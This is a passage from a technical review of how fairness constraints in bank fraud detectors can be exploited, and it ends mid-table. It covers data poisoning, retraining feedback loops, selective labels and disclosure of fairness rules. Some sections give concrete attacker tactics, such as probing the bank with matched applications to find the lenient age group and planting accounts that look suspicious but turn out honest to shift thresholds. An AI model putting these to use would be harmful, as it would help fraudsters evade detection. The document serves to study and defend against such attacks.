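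Some attacks make a model unfair without exploiting a fairness method. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) attack ordinary models, reasoning that many deployed systems have no fairness correction. Their attacker wants to widen the gap between two groups while keeping overall performance acceptable, so that people who monitor only performance won't notice.

The poisoned records pair one group with the good outcome and the other with the bad one, whatever their other features. Chan and Tong prove that with enough of these records, a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each feature separately, decides by group alone. The proof allows unlimited records, but their practical attack adds only a limited number. It trains a stand-in model, finds people whom that model doesn't yet classify by group, and adds copies of them with the outcome that matches their group. They report larger disparities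 than earlier attacks achieved across four types of model, with similar or slightly larger losses of accuracy.

A bank can't avoid this kind of poisoning by giving up fairness methods. A fairness constraint might even hinder the attack, because it penalises a model that decides by group, although Chan and Tong didn't test that. To test whether the constraint is the weakness, researchers have to train a fair model and an ordinary one on the same poisoned records and compare the damage. Chang and colleagues did this for some of their attacks, and the fair models were damaged more.

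### What no training method can guarantee

There are limits to what any algorithm can do against corrupted data, though better algorithms might stop all of these attacks. *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) considers an attacker who controls each training record with probability α. The attacker can replace those records with anything, and knows the true population, the clean data and the training method. The method receives only the corrupted data and has to select a classifier from a fixed list.

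The proof constructs two populations, each with a different classifier that is accurate and fair. The attacker corrupts the data so that both populations produce training sets that look the same. Any classifier the training method picks will be inaccurate or unfair for one of the populations, even with more data of the same kind. The result applies to fairness methods that act before, during or after training.

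For demographic parity, let P₀ and P₁ be the two groups' shares of the population. In the worst case, with a probability of at least one half, the chosen classifier's gap in flag rates exceeds that of a better classifier on the list by at least

α / [2P₀P₁(1 − α)],

up to the maximum possible gap of 1. The same classifier is also less accurate than the better one, by about α when α is small compared with the groups. For equal opportunity, the extra gap is α / [2(1 − α)P₁₀], where P₁₀ is the share of all records that are positive cases in the group with fewer of them.

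Both limits grow as the rarer group shrinks. With the BAF proportions and 1% of the records corrupted, the unavoidable gap is 2.9 points for demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the gap reaches its maximum, so the detector could catch all of one group's frauds and none of the other's. Even with 0.1% corrupted, the gap in catch rates is 12 points. The gap is smaller for predictive equality. If honest applicants count as the positive cases, the formula gives 2.2 points at 1% corruption, which is still nearly half of a 5% FPR.

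Konstantinov and Lampert prove that every method fails on some population with these group sizes, so no method can give these guarantees. The proof doesn't predict how a method will do on a bank's own applicants, who may be much easier to learn from.

A second pair of theorems shows that the attacker can also ensure that the chosen classifier is the most accurate one on the list but still unfair, by about α/(2P₀) for demographic parity. This is more worrying in practice because a bank that monitored only its detector's performance would not notice the problem.

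### Do randomised decisions help?

Blum and colleagues get better results against the same kind of attacker by letting the classifier make some decisions at random. With a small probability, their classifier ignores an applicant's features and flags the applicant with a fixed chance. The probability can differ between groups, so the training method can adjust a group's rate by small amounts. A method restricted to a fixed list of classifiers may have to switch to a much worse one to satisfy the constraint.

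How much this helps depends on the definition of fairness:

| Requirement | Accuracy an attacker with a share α of the data can cost |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | In proportion to α, as without a fairness constraint |
| Calibration (risk scores match actual fraud rates in each group) | At most in proportion to α |
| Equal opportunity | In proportion to √α |
| Equalized odds | A fixed amount, however small α is |
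| Predictive parity (flags are equally precise in each group) | A fixed amount, however small α is |

Under predictive parity, a tiny attack can do lasting damage. Suppose the smaller group is only as large as the attacker's share of the data. The attacker copies every record in that group with the outcome reversed. Nobody can then tell the group's frauds from its honest members, so at most half of the flags in that group appear correct. To equalise precision, the training method has to make its flags just as unreliable in the larger group. The fixed losses in the table rely on groups this small, so they don't mean that a few false records could ruin a detector when the smaller group is 23% of applicants.

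Equal opportunity falls in between because rates near 0 or 100% are hard to correct. If a detector catches 95% of one group's frauds, a few false records can make that look like 100%. The training method can't identify the false records, so its better option may be to raise the other group's catch rate to 100% too, which causes more false alarms. Predictive equality works the same way, except that it compares how often honest applicants pass. They usually pass about 95% of the time, which is also close to 100%.

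Randomisation protects accuracy more than fairness. Blum and colleagues require the groups' rates to match in the corrupted data and then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses on the true population. The true groups can still have unequal rates, so these results don't overturn Konstantinov and Lampert's limit on fairness.

A guarantee about accuracy is also weak in fraud detection. On the BAF-like data, a detector that never flags anyone would meet any guarantee that allows accuracy to fall by more than 1.1 points.

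### Training that tolerates false groups

Konstantinov and Lampert's attacker can change everything in a record. Someone who lies only about their age changes one field, and training can withstand that better. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) assumes an attacker who sees the whole training set, picks any share η of the records and changes the group in each at will. The other features and the outcomes stay correct.

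Their accuracy guarantee holds because false group labels in a share η of the records can change a classifier's measured error by at most η. The bank chooses the classifier with the lowest measured error, whose true error may be up to η higher than measured. The best fair classifier's measured error may also be up to η higher than its true error. The bank's choice is therefore at most 2η less accurate than the best fair classifier.

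Fairness is harder to protect because Celis and colleagues measure it as a ratio, the lowest group's rate divided by the highest. If a detector flags only 20 honest people in one group, an attacker can double that group's recorded count by falsely labelling another 20 flagged honest people as members. The training method needs to avoid classifiers whose apparent fairness depends on so few records.

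It does this with a quantity called λ. Under predictive equality, count the honest people whom the best fair classifier flags in each group, and divide each count by the total number of records. λ is a known lower limit on the smallest of these shares. Training then minimises the measured error under two constraints, leaving aside a small allowance for sampling error:

1. In every recorded group, flagged honest people make up at least λ − η of all records.
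2. The recorded fairness ratio is at least τ × [(1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ)]², where τ is the ratio the bank wants.

The first, the stability constraint, rules out classifiers whose ratio a few false labels could change completely. The second is looser than the bank's real target so that the method doesn't reject the best fair classifier when false labels make it look unfair. If η is less than half of λ, the true ratio falls short of the target by little more than 8ητ/(λ − 2η), which is of the order of η/λ.

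For a bank, λ is small. If the best fair detector flags 5% of honest over-50s, those people make up 1.13% of the BAF-like records. With a target ratio of 1, the guarantee then depends on the number of false ages as follows:

| False ages in 100,000 records | Guaranteed ratio of the true FPRs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | No guarantee |

The best ordinary models on the BAF data already had a ratio of about 0.3, so the guarantee with 100 false ages is weaker than what a bank would get without any fairness method. The actual result might be much better than the guarantee.

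For predictive equality, the stability constraint also requires the detector to flag at least a minimum share of honest people in every group, because small changes in two very small rates can greatly change their ratio. The bank could avoid this by comparing the shares of honest applicants who pass instead. That raises λ to 21%, and with 1,000 false ages the guaranteed ratio is 0.59. But the ordinary detector in Case B already achieves a ratio of 0.92, passing 89% of honest older applicants and 97% of honest younger ones, so the new guarantee is no more useful than the old one.

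Celis and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than theirs, at least for demographic parity and for reasonably flexible classifiers such as decision trees. Without a lower limit like λ, no method can guarantee both reasonable accuracy and reasonable fairness, however few labels are false. With such a limit, no method can guarantee an accuracy loss below η, compared with the 2η that theirs achieves. If a method keeps its fairness loss below roughly η/(20λ), its error is in some cases at least five percentage points above that of the best fair classifier.

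When η is small, the proven upper limit on the loss of fairness is about 8η/λ. The proven lower limit is about η/(20λ), which has the same form but is 160 times smaller. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a better method that could tolerate a realistic number of false ages, but it doesn't provide one either.

This also explains how Jo and colleagues could defeat Celis and colleagues' method, one of the two robust methods they tested. If two groups are the same size and half of each are positive cases, λ is at most 25% under equal opportunity. At η = 3.2%, the permitted fairness loss is then greater than 1, so even a completely unfair result wouldn't contradict the theorem.

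### Random mistakes and deliberate ones

Group labels that are wrong at random are easier to handle in training. Suppose 5% of the applicants in each age group enter the wrong one by accident. In Case B, the ordinary detector's recorded FPRs would be about 9.6% and 3.3%, while the true ones are 10.7% and 3.2%. The gap looks smaller than it is because the errors mix the groups. If the bank knows the error rate, it can calculate the true gap. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) takes this approach, and its appendix explains why applying the usual constraint directly to the noisy labels can leave the model biased between the true groups.

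A method that corrects for random errors in group labels can fail when an attacker chooses which labels to change. Celis and colleagues compared an earlier method of this kind with their own on 1,000 synthetic records. The attacker took people whom the best fair classifier correctly rejected by a wide margin and recorded them in the other group. With 5% of the labels changed, the earlier method's accuracy fell from 100% to 80%, while the new method's stayed above 99%. Both methods kept the fairness ratio close to the target of 0.8.

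On COMPAS, with gender as the attribute and 3.5% of the labels changed, the ratio between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 0.92 with the new method and 0.80 with the ordinary model. Accuracy fell sharply, from 67% to 60%. An older method that adjusts a model after training reached a ratio of 0.87 with 65% accuracy, so some banks might reasonably prefer it. Under a second attack, which changed the group labels of people the classifier had wrongly rejected, the older method did worse than the new one on both the ratio and accuracy.

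### What a bank could check

All of Celis and colleagues' guarantees depend on a known upper limit on η. A bank can estimate this limit by checking a random sample of its training records against a reliable register. If it checks 3,000 records and finds no false age groups, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are false. For the BAF-like data it would need a limit nearer 0.01%, so it would have to check about 30,000 records and find no errors. It would also have to repeat the check whenever the training data changed.

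Checking dates of birth against a register can't reveal stolen identities, though. Those that the bank has already labelled as fraud don't matter for predictive equality, but undiscovered frauds do, because the data record them as honest customers. Their outcome labels are wrong too, but Celis and colleagues extend their guarantee to attackers who can alter both features and outcomes, so the bank can count these records towards η. If the bank misses one fraud for every ten it finds, the BAF-like data contain about 110 undiscovered frauds, which is already enough to reduce the guaranteed ratio almost to zero.

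The bank can estimate λ by multiplying the smallest group's share of honest applicants by its target FPR. Confirming the estimate is harder, because the bank would have to accept a random sample of flagged applicants to find out how many are honest.

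## What happens when the model is retrained on the fraudsters' response?

Banks retrain their detectors because fraudsters keep changing their methods. When fraudsters switch to whichever declared age gets past the detector more often, the switch changes the data used to train the next model. They do this unintentionally, unlike an attacker who plants false records to corrupt the model.

### All the fraud moves to one age group

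In Case B of the made-up example, the scores ignore declared age and the bank sets a separate threshold for each age group. A fraudulent application then passes 36% of the time with a younger identity and 60% of the time with an older one. Among 100,000 applications in the same proportions as BAF, 414 of the 1,107 frauds use an older identity, and the bank misses about 500 frauds in total.

Suppose the fraudsters work out which age group passes more often, and all 1,107 declare themselves over 50. The fraud rate rises from 1.8% to 4.7% among older applications and falls to zero among younger ones. The bank now misses about 665 frauds.

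When the bank retrains, a model that reads age learns that an older age is a strong sign of fraud and that a younger applicant is almost certainly honest. If the bank only has to keep its overall false positive rate (FPR) at 5%, the best detector for these data flags nobody under 50 and uses its whole allowance of false positives on the over-50s. If the bank must also equalise the groups' FPRs, what the model has learned about age doesn't help. Adding a fixed penalty to every older applicant's score raises the threshold that 5% of honest over-50s exceed by the same amount as the penalty, so no decision changes. FairGBM would have the same limit, because its constraint also counts only honest applicants.

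| Bank's rule, after all the fraud has moved | Honest over-50s refused | Honest younger applicants refused | Fraud missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, age ignored | 10.7% | 3.2% | 44% |
| Overall cap only, retrained model reads age | 22% | 0% | 27% |
| Equal FPRs | 5% | 5% | 60% |

The 27% in the middle row wouldn't last, because a fraudster who went back to a younger identity would pass every time, and the model would have to be retrained again. With these scores, the process could settle at only one point, where about 43% of frauds use an older identity and frauds pass equally often with either age. At that point the thresholds are the same for everyone, so honest over-50s are again refused more than three times as often as honest younger people. Whether a real bank would settle there or keep overshooting depends on how quickly the bank and the fraudsters react.

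Equal FPRs end the cycle of retraining and switching identities, but all the fraud ends up in the older group. The bank misses about 165 more frauds than before the fraudsters switched. It also refuses about 3,800 honest younger applicants, 77% of all its wrongful refusals, even though their group no longer contains any fraud. Those refusals still deter fraudsters, who would return to younger identities if the bank stopped checking them. Honest over-50s keep their 5% FPR, but thieves now have more reason to steal their identities.

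Retraining can still help if the model gets better at telling frauds from honest applications within the older group, where it now has 1,107 examples to learn from instead of 414. To remove the reward for claiming to be older, it would have to widen the gap between the scores of frauds and honest applications in that group by 0.61 points. It would have no new examples of fraud with a younger identity.

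### Tests of shifting fraud

Nobody has published an experiment in which fraudsters change their declared age in response to a fairness method and the bank then retrains its model. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested a related shift, in which fraudsters keep their group but change their methods. The researchers added two artificial features to real account applications that had an artificial group label. These features made fraud easier to recognise in one group, while the groups' sizes and fraud rates were kept equal.

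The experiment used 50 models, trained on the first six months of data and tested on the last two. In one version of the test data, the two features still worked. In another, the group's fraudsters had adapted, so the features were no longer informative. A third dataset, used for comparison, never had the features.

The models that looked best before the fraudsters adapted lost both accuracy and fairness afterwards, and were then neither the best nor the fairest. They did even worse than models that had never seen the two features. Pombal and colleagues call them "lazy", because they had relied on the two easy features and failed to learn useful patterns in the rest of the data.

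The loss of accuracy generalizes more readily to a real bank than the loss of fairness. Pombal and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' FPRs. Fraudsters alone can't change that ratio until the bank retrains, so the simulation presumably altered the two features for honest people as well.

Other researchers can run tests of this kind on two of the artificial BAF datasets. In both, the two age groups are equal in size, and the pattern changes after the sixth month, where Jesus and colleagues split the training data from the test data.

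| Dataset | Training months | Test months |
|---|---|---|
| Variant IV | Fraud rate of 1.7% in the older group and 0.3% in the younger | 1.5% in both |
| Variant V | Fraud rate of 1.1% in both, with fraud easier to recognise in the younger group | 1.1% in both, with that advantage gone |

Models caught less fraud on Variant IV than on a similar dataset whose fraud rates stayed unequal. The loss was much larger on Variant V, with no gain in fairness. Jesus and colleagues compare Variant V to fraudsters learning to escape detection. They suggest that Variant IV could result from a bias in how a bank collected its training data.

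Variant IV can also represent fraud moving between declared groups, but in the opposite direction to the one at issue here. Older identities make up 85% of the fraud in training and 50% afterwards, as if fraudsters were leaving a group that the detector had started to treat harshly. A lenient threshold for older applicants would draw fraud towards them. Jesus and colleagues also tested only models without a fairness method and trained each one once, so their results cover only one round of training and response.

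### Refused applicants can't prove the bank wrong

A bank that retrains its model needs to know which past applications were fraudulent. It eventually discovers many of the frauds it approved, but it never learns which of the applicants it refused were honest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Pombal and colleagues write that it is common practice to put refused applications back into the training data as examples of fraud. A short calculation shows what this does to a threshold. Suppose the bank refuses 5 of every 100 honest applicants and records all five as frauds. The next time it sets the threshold, its records contain 95 honest people, and it picks the score that 5% of them exceed. If the new model ranks people as the old one did, the bank now refuses another 4.75 of the original 100. Its true FPR is 9.75%, while its records show 5%. After n rounds the true rate is

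1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 18.5% at the fourth.

In their second experiment, Pombal and colleagues ran four such rounds with the applicants' real age groups. Each round set the threshold on one month of data and tested it on the next, and each new round moved both forward by a month. The training data covered three months at first and grew each round. From the second round on, they set the threshold on data in which every application the previous model had flagged counted as fraud. They also had the true outcomes, so they could compare the FPR a bank would have seen with the real one.

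With a single threshold, the older group's true FPR rose from 8% to 30%, while the bank would have believed its overall rate was 5%. The paper's text gives the younger group's rate as 15% both before and after. That must be a misprint, because the same sentence describes a threefold increase. A rise from about 5% to 15% would fit. When the Case B scores are put through the same four rounds with no change in the ranking, the rates end at 33% for older applicants and 14% for younger ones. The close match is partly luck, because those scores were never fitted to this experiment, but relabelling refusals as fraud is clearly enough to cause a rise of this size.

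Pombal and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a separate threshold for each group, set to equalise the recorded FPRs. The true FPRs still tended to drift apart as the false labels accumulated, though the text gives no rates for this version. According to their poster, the group thresholds became less effective on the test data but appeared to stay effective on the data used to set them. Relabelling refusals can't explain the drift by itself, since it would take both groups to the same rate, 18.5%. The training is a likelier cause, because the model learns from wrongly refused people that applicants like them are frauds, and more of those wrongly refused may belong to one group. Training only on recent months seemed to bring the true FPR closer to the recorded one, but it widened the gap between the groups.

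A bank might instead leave refused applications out of its fairness check. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the bank will then always appear perfectly fair by one common criterion, equal opportunity, even when it isn't. In the paper, which studies lending, this criterion compares how often people in each group who would repay get a loan. The equivalent in fraud detection is predictive equality, which compares how honest people in each group are treated. When the check covers only accepted applicants, the acceptance rate of honest people is 100% in every group.

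The bank could also have a model guess the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how wrong guesses distort the result. In each group,

measured acceptance rate of honest people = true rate × (1 − rε/h),

where r is the share of applications the bank refuses, ε is the guessed share of honest people among those refused minus the true share, and h is the share of all applications that the bank counts as honest after guessing. In the example where all fraud has moved to older identities, 72% of the flagged older applications come from honest people. If the bank guesses 50%, it measures an FPR of 3.5% for that group instead of 5%. It would then think it was being too lenient with older applicants and refuse more of them in the name of equality.

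Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays below a chosen limit if the measured gap and the distortion are each below half that limit. The conditions are stricter for equal opportunity. Since nobody can observe the distortion directly, they estimate it from accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, and their algorithm accepts some doubtful applicants to learn from them. On partly simulated data, the algorithm did about as well as a system given every true outcome. The researchers assume that people can't change their group.

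Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, but giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of being picked.

Selective labels can also make a system more lenient. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study an institution that labels most of its new training data with its own model's decisions, while applicants improve their features to get accepted. The model labels everyone it accepts as qualified, so each round of training data contains more positive examples and the next model accepts more people. If humans label too few examples independently, the model ends up accepting everyone. A bank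 that usually discovers the frauds it missed has a check on this drift towards leniency, but none on the drift towards strictness. The check is weaker for accounts that receive illicit payments, because the bank may never notice them.

Xie and Zhang also found that requiring equal acceptance rates in every round can keep a disadvantaged group disadvantaged, because it removes that group's chance to overtake the other. This result depends on applicants actually becoming better qualified when they change their features, which is a reasonable assumption for students but not for fraudsters.

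### Could an attacker loosen a threshold on purpose?

This argument is reasoning, not an experimental finding. A bank that sets a separate flagging threshold for each group raises the threshold for over-50s when it seems to be flagging too many honest older applicants. An attacker who wants that threshold raised therefore needs older identities that look suspicious but turn out to be honest.

If the bank records every refusal as fraud, the attacker can't raise the threshold this way as long as the model ranks people as before. An application above the current threshold never counts as honest, so the next threshold can't be higher. But the attacker can limit how far it falls. In Case B, the older group's threshold would drop from 2.26 to 1.91 in the next round, because the bank counts the honest applicants it refused as fraudsters. If the attacker opens 1,000 accounts with scores just under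 2.26 and uses them lawfully until the bank labels them, the threshold drops only to about 2.2. Frauds with older identities then pass 58% of the time instead of 46%.

This looks like a poor investment. It lets through about 130 more of the 1,107 frauds in the same period, so the attacker has to maintain seven or eight well-behaved accounts for each extra success. The attack becomes more worthwhile if the attacker can drain those accounts after the bank has labelled them honest. Some accounts may also have this effect without anyone planning it. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats every case as unknown unless it is confirmed as fraud, since an audit may have missed the fraud or never taken place. It assumes that each fraud is equally likely to go unrecorded. That assumption fails if fraudsters put their least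 visible accounts under older identities, and the undiscovered frauds then count as honest older customers.

An attacker can maintain fewer accounts if the bank accepts some flagged applications at random to find out whether they are honest. Suppose the bank lets through 1% of them and counts each outcome a hundred times. The attacker sends 1,000 very suspicious applications with older identities, about ten get through, and the attacker uses those accounts as an honest customer would. The bank counts them as 1,000 honest people whom it would have refused, so the older group's measured FPR rises from 5% to 9%. The earlier poisoning example had the same distortion, and the bank's correction let 85% of frauds with older identities pass, but here the attacker has to maintain only ten accounts. The other 990 identities are wasted, which matters less if the attacker invented them. A sample this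 small would be unreliable even without an attack, since it would include only about 11 honest applicants over 50.

Banks may also have to adjust thresholds before they know which accounts were fraudulent. *Tabular Data Normalization for Deep Learning*, a project page from Instituto Superior Técnico, a Lisbon university that works with Feedzai, describes estimating current fraud rates without true labels to adjust thresholds. An attacker who could sway that estimate could influence the thresholds before any account was labelled.

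### Fairness when people choose how to behave

Chouldechova's conflict between equal error rates and equally precise flags arises when groups have different fraud rates, which the equation takes as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people decide whether to comply with a rule after considering how the classifier will treat them. Let T be the chance that someone who complies gets the favourable decision, F the chance for someone who doesn't, r the value of that decision, which they call the stakes, and c the person's cost of complying. The person complies if

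r × (T − F) ≥ c.

In a fraud detector, T is one minus the FPR and F is the miss rate. Under the separate thresholds of Case B, T − F is 59 percentage points for younger applicants and 35 for older ones. Being honest therefore raises an older applicant's chance of not being flagged by less, even though predictive equality makes T the same for both groups.

Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always get equal error rates and equally precise decisions if it may vary the stakes. It first equalises the error rates by making some decisions at random. Then it raises the stakes for the group with lower compliance until both groups comply equally often, which removes Chouldechova's conflict. In one example, the cost of complying has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without a reward, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. A reward for Y alone brings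 Y up to 50%. The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for people in different groups.

Sometimes the institution can avoid that. If X's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, then equal and fairly large stakes bring both groups to 84% compliance. This works whenever there is some non-negative cost that the same share of each group falls below. If complying is harder for Y at every level, as in the first example, only unequal stakes will work. In a third example, the institution can keep the stakes equal only by punishing compliance, which lowers it to 16% in both groups.

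Penn and Patty assume that nobody can change groups. In the first example, a favourable decision is worth nothing to a member of X and something to a member of Y, so every member of X would want to declare Y. If their scores behaved like those of Y's real members, 84% would comply at Y's stakes. With groups of equal size, compliance in the declared group Y would then be 67%, and nobody would be left in declared group X for comparison. Equal stakes remove this motive, but people may still prefer the other group's decision rule. The model also suits tax compliance or benefit claims better than identity theft, since a professional thief isn't considering whether to open an honest account.

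*To Be, or Not to Be* (Kim and Loury, 2018) presents an economic model in which employers judge job applicants partly by their group's reputation, and applicants can pass as members of the other group with some effort or expense. The most able people gain most from switching to the group with the better reputation. When they switch, that group's reputation improves further and the reputation of the group they left gets worse, so inequality can become larger than it could be with fixed identities. If switching is easy enough, even equality is unstable, because any small difference in reputation leads to more switching.

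Fraudsters reverse this selection, because they raise the fraud rate of whichever group they join. When an ordinary detector that uses age is retrained, it becomes stricter on that group, which makes the group less attractive to the next fraudster. Requiring equal FPRs removes this correction, because the group's fraud rate can then rise without its threshold becoming stricter.

Honest applicants who switch do affect the threshold. In Case B, some honest younger people may claim to be over 50 to lower their risk of refusal. They have lower scores than real over-50s, so they reduce the group's recorded FPR, and the bank lowers the group's threshold to bring that FPR back to 5%. If a tenth of honest younger applicants did this, the FPR of real over-50s would rise to 6.2%. If half did, the group's recorded FPR would still be 5%, but the FPR of real over-50s would reach 9.1%, not far below the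 10.7% they faced before the bank adopted a fairness method.

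## Does publishing the fairness rule help attackers?

To exploit a fairness method, a fraudster has to claim to belong to the group that the detector treats more leniently. A bank might make that group easier to identify by publishing its fairness criterion, thresholds or error rates, but some of these reveal much more than others.

Each group's miss rate is the most useful figure to a fraudster, because the difference between the two rates is the spoofing gain if fraudsters run the same schemes under both ages. Thresholds are harder to use, because the same pair can go with very different gains. Both banks in the made-up example set the same thresholds, but the gain from a false older age is 24 percentage points in Case B, where the model ignores age, and zero in Case A, where the model penalises older ages. The false positive rates (FPRs) are even less useful, because they are 5% for both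 groups in both cases.

### Openness and secrecy

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue for openness because institutions that make decisions about people act partly on the public's behalf but also have their own interests. A bank may have a good reason to keep its fraud detector secret, such as preventing gaming, or it may be hiding mistakes that mostly hurt other people, and outsiders can't tell which without some disclosure. They therefore want large gaps between groups' error rates to create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure.

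They consider error rates safe to publish because these don't help anyone cheat the system. In fraud detection, that is roughly true of false positive rates, but miss rates can help attackers. They also want institutions to give different information to different audiences, so under their proposal a bank could publish its fairness criterion and false positive rates, and show its thresholds and miss rates only to a regulator.

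Openness also makes decisions easier to contest. If a bank has promised equal FPRs across ages and publishes the rates, older customers can object when it breaks the promise. Honest applicants may also use the published information to avoid an unjustified refusal, which Cofone and Strandburg don't count as gaming. But applicants would need to know which details of an application look suspicious, and they can't learn that from the fairness rule alone. Publishing the rule therefore helps them challenge the bank more than it helps them get approved.

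The argument for secrecy is that fraudsters who don't know the rule will choose ages for other reasons. In Case B, the bank misses about 165 more frauds per 100,000 applications once every fraudster declares an older age, so secrecy could prevent at most that many missed frauds in this example. Cofone and Strandburg's earlier work found that people have little power to game even a transparent system, but it considered loan applicants and job candidates rather than thieves with a list of stolen identities.

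### Publishing a list of possible rules

*Partial Fairness Awareness* proposes a compromise between openness and secrecy. In its model, people can spend effort or money to change their features, but they can't change their group. The ordinary threshold lies between the strict one for the advantaged group and the lenient one for the disadvantaged group.

If the rule is public, everyone knows what score they need. Advantaged people can then spend enough to reach their stricter threshold, which can cause a fairness reversal. If the rule is hidden, everyone aims for the ordinary threshold. Advantaged people who just reach it still fall short of their own threshold, while disadvantaged people spend more than they need to, or may give up because the target looks too far away. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, fewer qualified people get accepted when the rule is hidden.

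The compromise is to publish a list of rules the institution might be using without revealing which one applies. The list might contain demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and no fairness rule at all. Applicants then learn from experience:

1. Start by believing equally in every rule on the list, which means 25% each for four rules.
2. Choose the change to the application that gives the best expected chance of acceptance, minus the cost of the change.
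3. Apply, and see whether the institution accepts or refuses.
4. Update the belief in each rule m, rescale the beliefs so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The update in step 4 is

new belief in m ∝ old belief in m × P(decision ∣ application, m)^η,

where η controls how fast people learn. Suppose someone believes equally in two rules, and gets accepted with an application that had an 80% chance under one and a 40% chance under the other. With η = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian updating, the belief in the first rule rises to 67%. With η = 0.5 it rises to 59%. The paper proves that beliefs converge on the true rule exponentially fast, as long as the rules on the list lead to different decisions.

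The experiments used data on income, credit-card default and diabetes, and a simulated set of mobile payments made for fraud research. People interacted with the classifier for up to 40 rounds. According to the paper, publishing a list led to smaller gaps in acceptance rates than publishing the rule, and to more acceptances of qualified people than hiding it. These comparisons appear only as charts, but there are exact figures for how the compromise performed at different learning speeds:

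| Learning speed η | Gap in acceptance rates, round 5 | Round 40 | Qualified people accepted, round 5 | Round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.0 points | 18.8 points | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| 0.1 | 18.1 points | 19.3 points | 55.3% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 18.2 points | 19.6 points | 56.1% | 59.7% |

More qualified people get in as applicants learn the rule, but the gap between the groups also grows. This suggests that the compromise mostly delays the effects of publication. Once applicants have worked out the true rule, they know as much as if the institution had published it, so the gap probably won't stay smaller.

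The main experiments may have stopped before people had learned much. They used a learning speed of η = 0.002, at which the formula barely changes anyone's beliefs. Even if every decision were ten times as likely under the true rule as under each alternative, 40 rounds would raise belief in the true rule from 25% to only about 29%. But *Partial Fairness Awareness* also has charts in which beliefs converge quickly, so those runs must have used a higher speed or a different formula.

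Another theoretical study gives partial disclosure some support. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) model people who see a noisy version of a scoring rule, where one group can change its features more easily than the other. When people weigh this information against their earlier beliefs, the gap in net benefit between the groups is often smallest at an intermediate level of noise. When people treat the noisy rule as accurate, the gap narrows because the group that can change more easily wastes more effort on the wrong features. In this second case, both groups would be better off with full information, so narrowing the gap this way has little value.

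### Does the list hide anything from a fraudster?

The case against hiding the rule is weaker in fraud detection. *Partial Fairness Awareness* measures welfare by how many truly qualified people get accepted, and in its model people can become qualified through their own efforts, such as taking a training course. In bank fraud detection, honest applicants are already qualified, and improving an application doesn't make a fraudster honest. The paper's experiment on simulated payment data doesn't change this, because the people in it respond as they do in the other experiments.

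A list of rules may also hide very little. The table shows how much a fraudster would gain by declaring an older age under each of four rules a bank might list, using the made-up scores and an overall FPR of 5%.

| Rule the bank is using | Gain in Case A | Gain in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | −22 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | 0 | +24 points |
| Demographic parity | +2 points | +24 points |

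In Case B, declaring an older age never hurts, so a fraudster can do it without knowing which rule applies. In Case A, declaring a younger age is much better under one rule and almost as good or equally good under the others. The fraudster mainly needs to know whether the model itself penalises an older age, and the list doesn't show that.

Fraudsters can apply to find out which age group passes more often. Suppose a fraudster sends the Case B bank 20 applications with younger identities and 20 with older ones, then picks the age group that passed more often. This will be the right choice about 94% of the time. Around 19 of the 40 applications will also get through, so the fraudster makes money while testing.

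Submitting matched pairs of applications that differ only in the declared age is quicker. In Case B, the two applications get different decisions about 24% of the time, and when they do, the one declaring the older age always passes. An attacker who submits eleven pairs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference, assuming the bank doesn't limit repeated applications, notice the matching forms or change its thresholds in the meantime.

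Secrecy therefore protects a bank mainly against fraudsters who have only a few identities and nobody to learn from. An organised group could find the lenient age with a few dozen attempts and then keep using it, so publishing only the criterion and FPRs saves such a group little work.

### Correcting guesses about people in the training data

Knowing that a model is fair can also help an attacker discover private facts about the people whose data trained it. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, studied an attacker who has every column of the training set except the sensitive attribute and knows the model's decision on each record.

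Suppose a bank stores its customers' ethnicity in a separate file and uses it only to train a detector with equal FPRs. An attacker has all the data except ethnicity on 12 honest applicants, 4 of whom the detector flags. From their names and addresses, the attacker guesses that 6 belong to a minority and 6 to the majority. The detector flags 3 of the supposed minority members and 1 of the supposed majority members.

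This guess can't be right. If the FPRs are exactly equal, a third of each group must be flagged, because a third of all 12 people are. No single change would achieve this, so the attacker must have put at least two people in the wrong group. The smallest correction moves one flagged person from the supposed minority to the majority and one unflagged person the other way, which leaves two flagged people among the six in each group. The attacker moves the two people whose groups seemed least certain.

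The attacker may still pick the wrong two people, in which case the correction adds mistakes. Ferry and colleagues reduce that risk by putting a larger penalty on changing confident guesses. They also allow for models that are only approximately fair. A solver then finds the set of changes with the smallest total penalty, usually in less than a second, because it only has to decide how many flagged and unflagged people to move in each direction.

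The method was tested on three American datasets. The attacker first trained a model to guess the missing attribute on a separate sample of people whose attributes were known. The table shows the share of correct guesses before and after the correction, when the target model used group-specific thresholds to meet each criterion.

| Task and hidden attribute | First guess | Corrected, demographic parity | Corrected, predictive equality | Corrected, equal opportunity |
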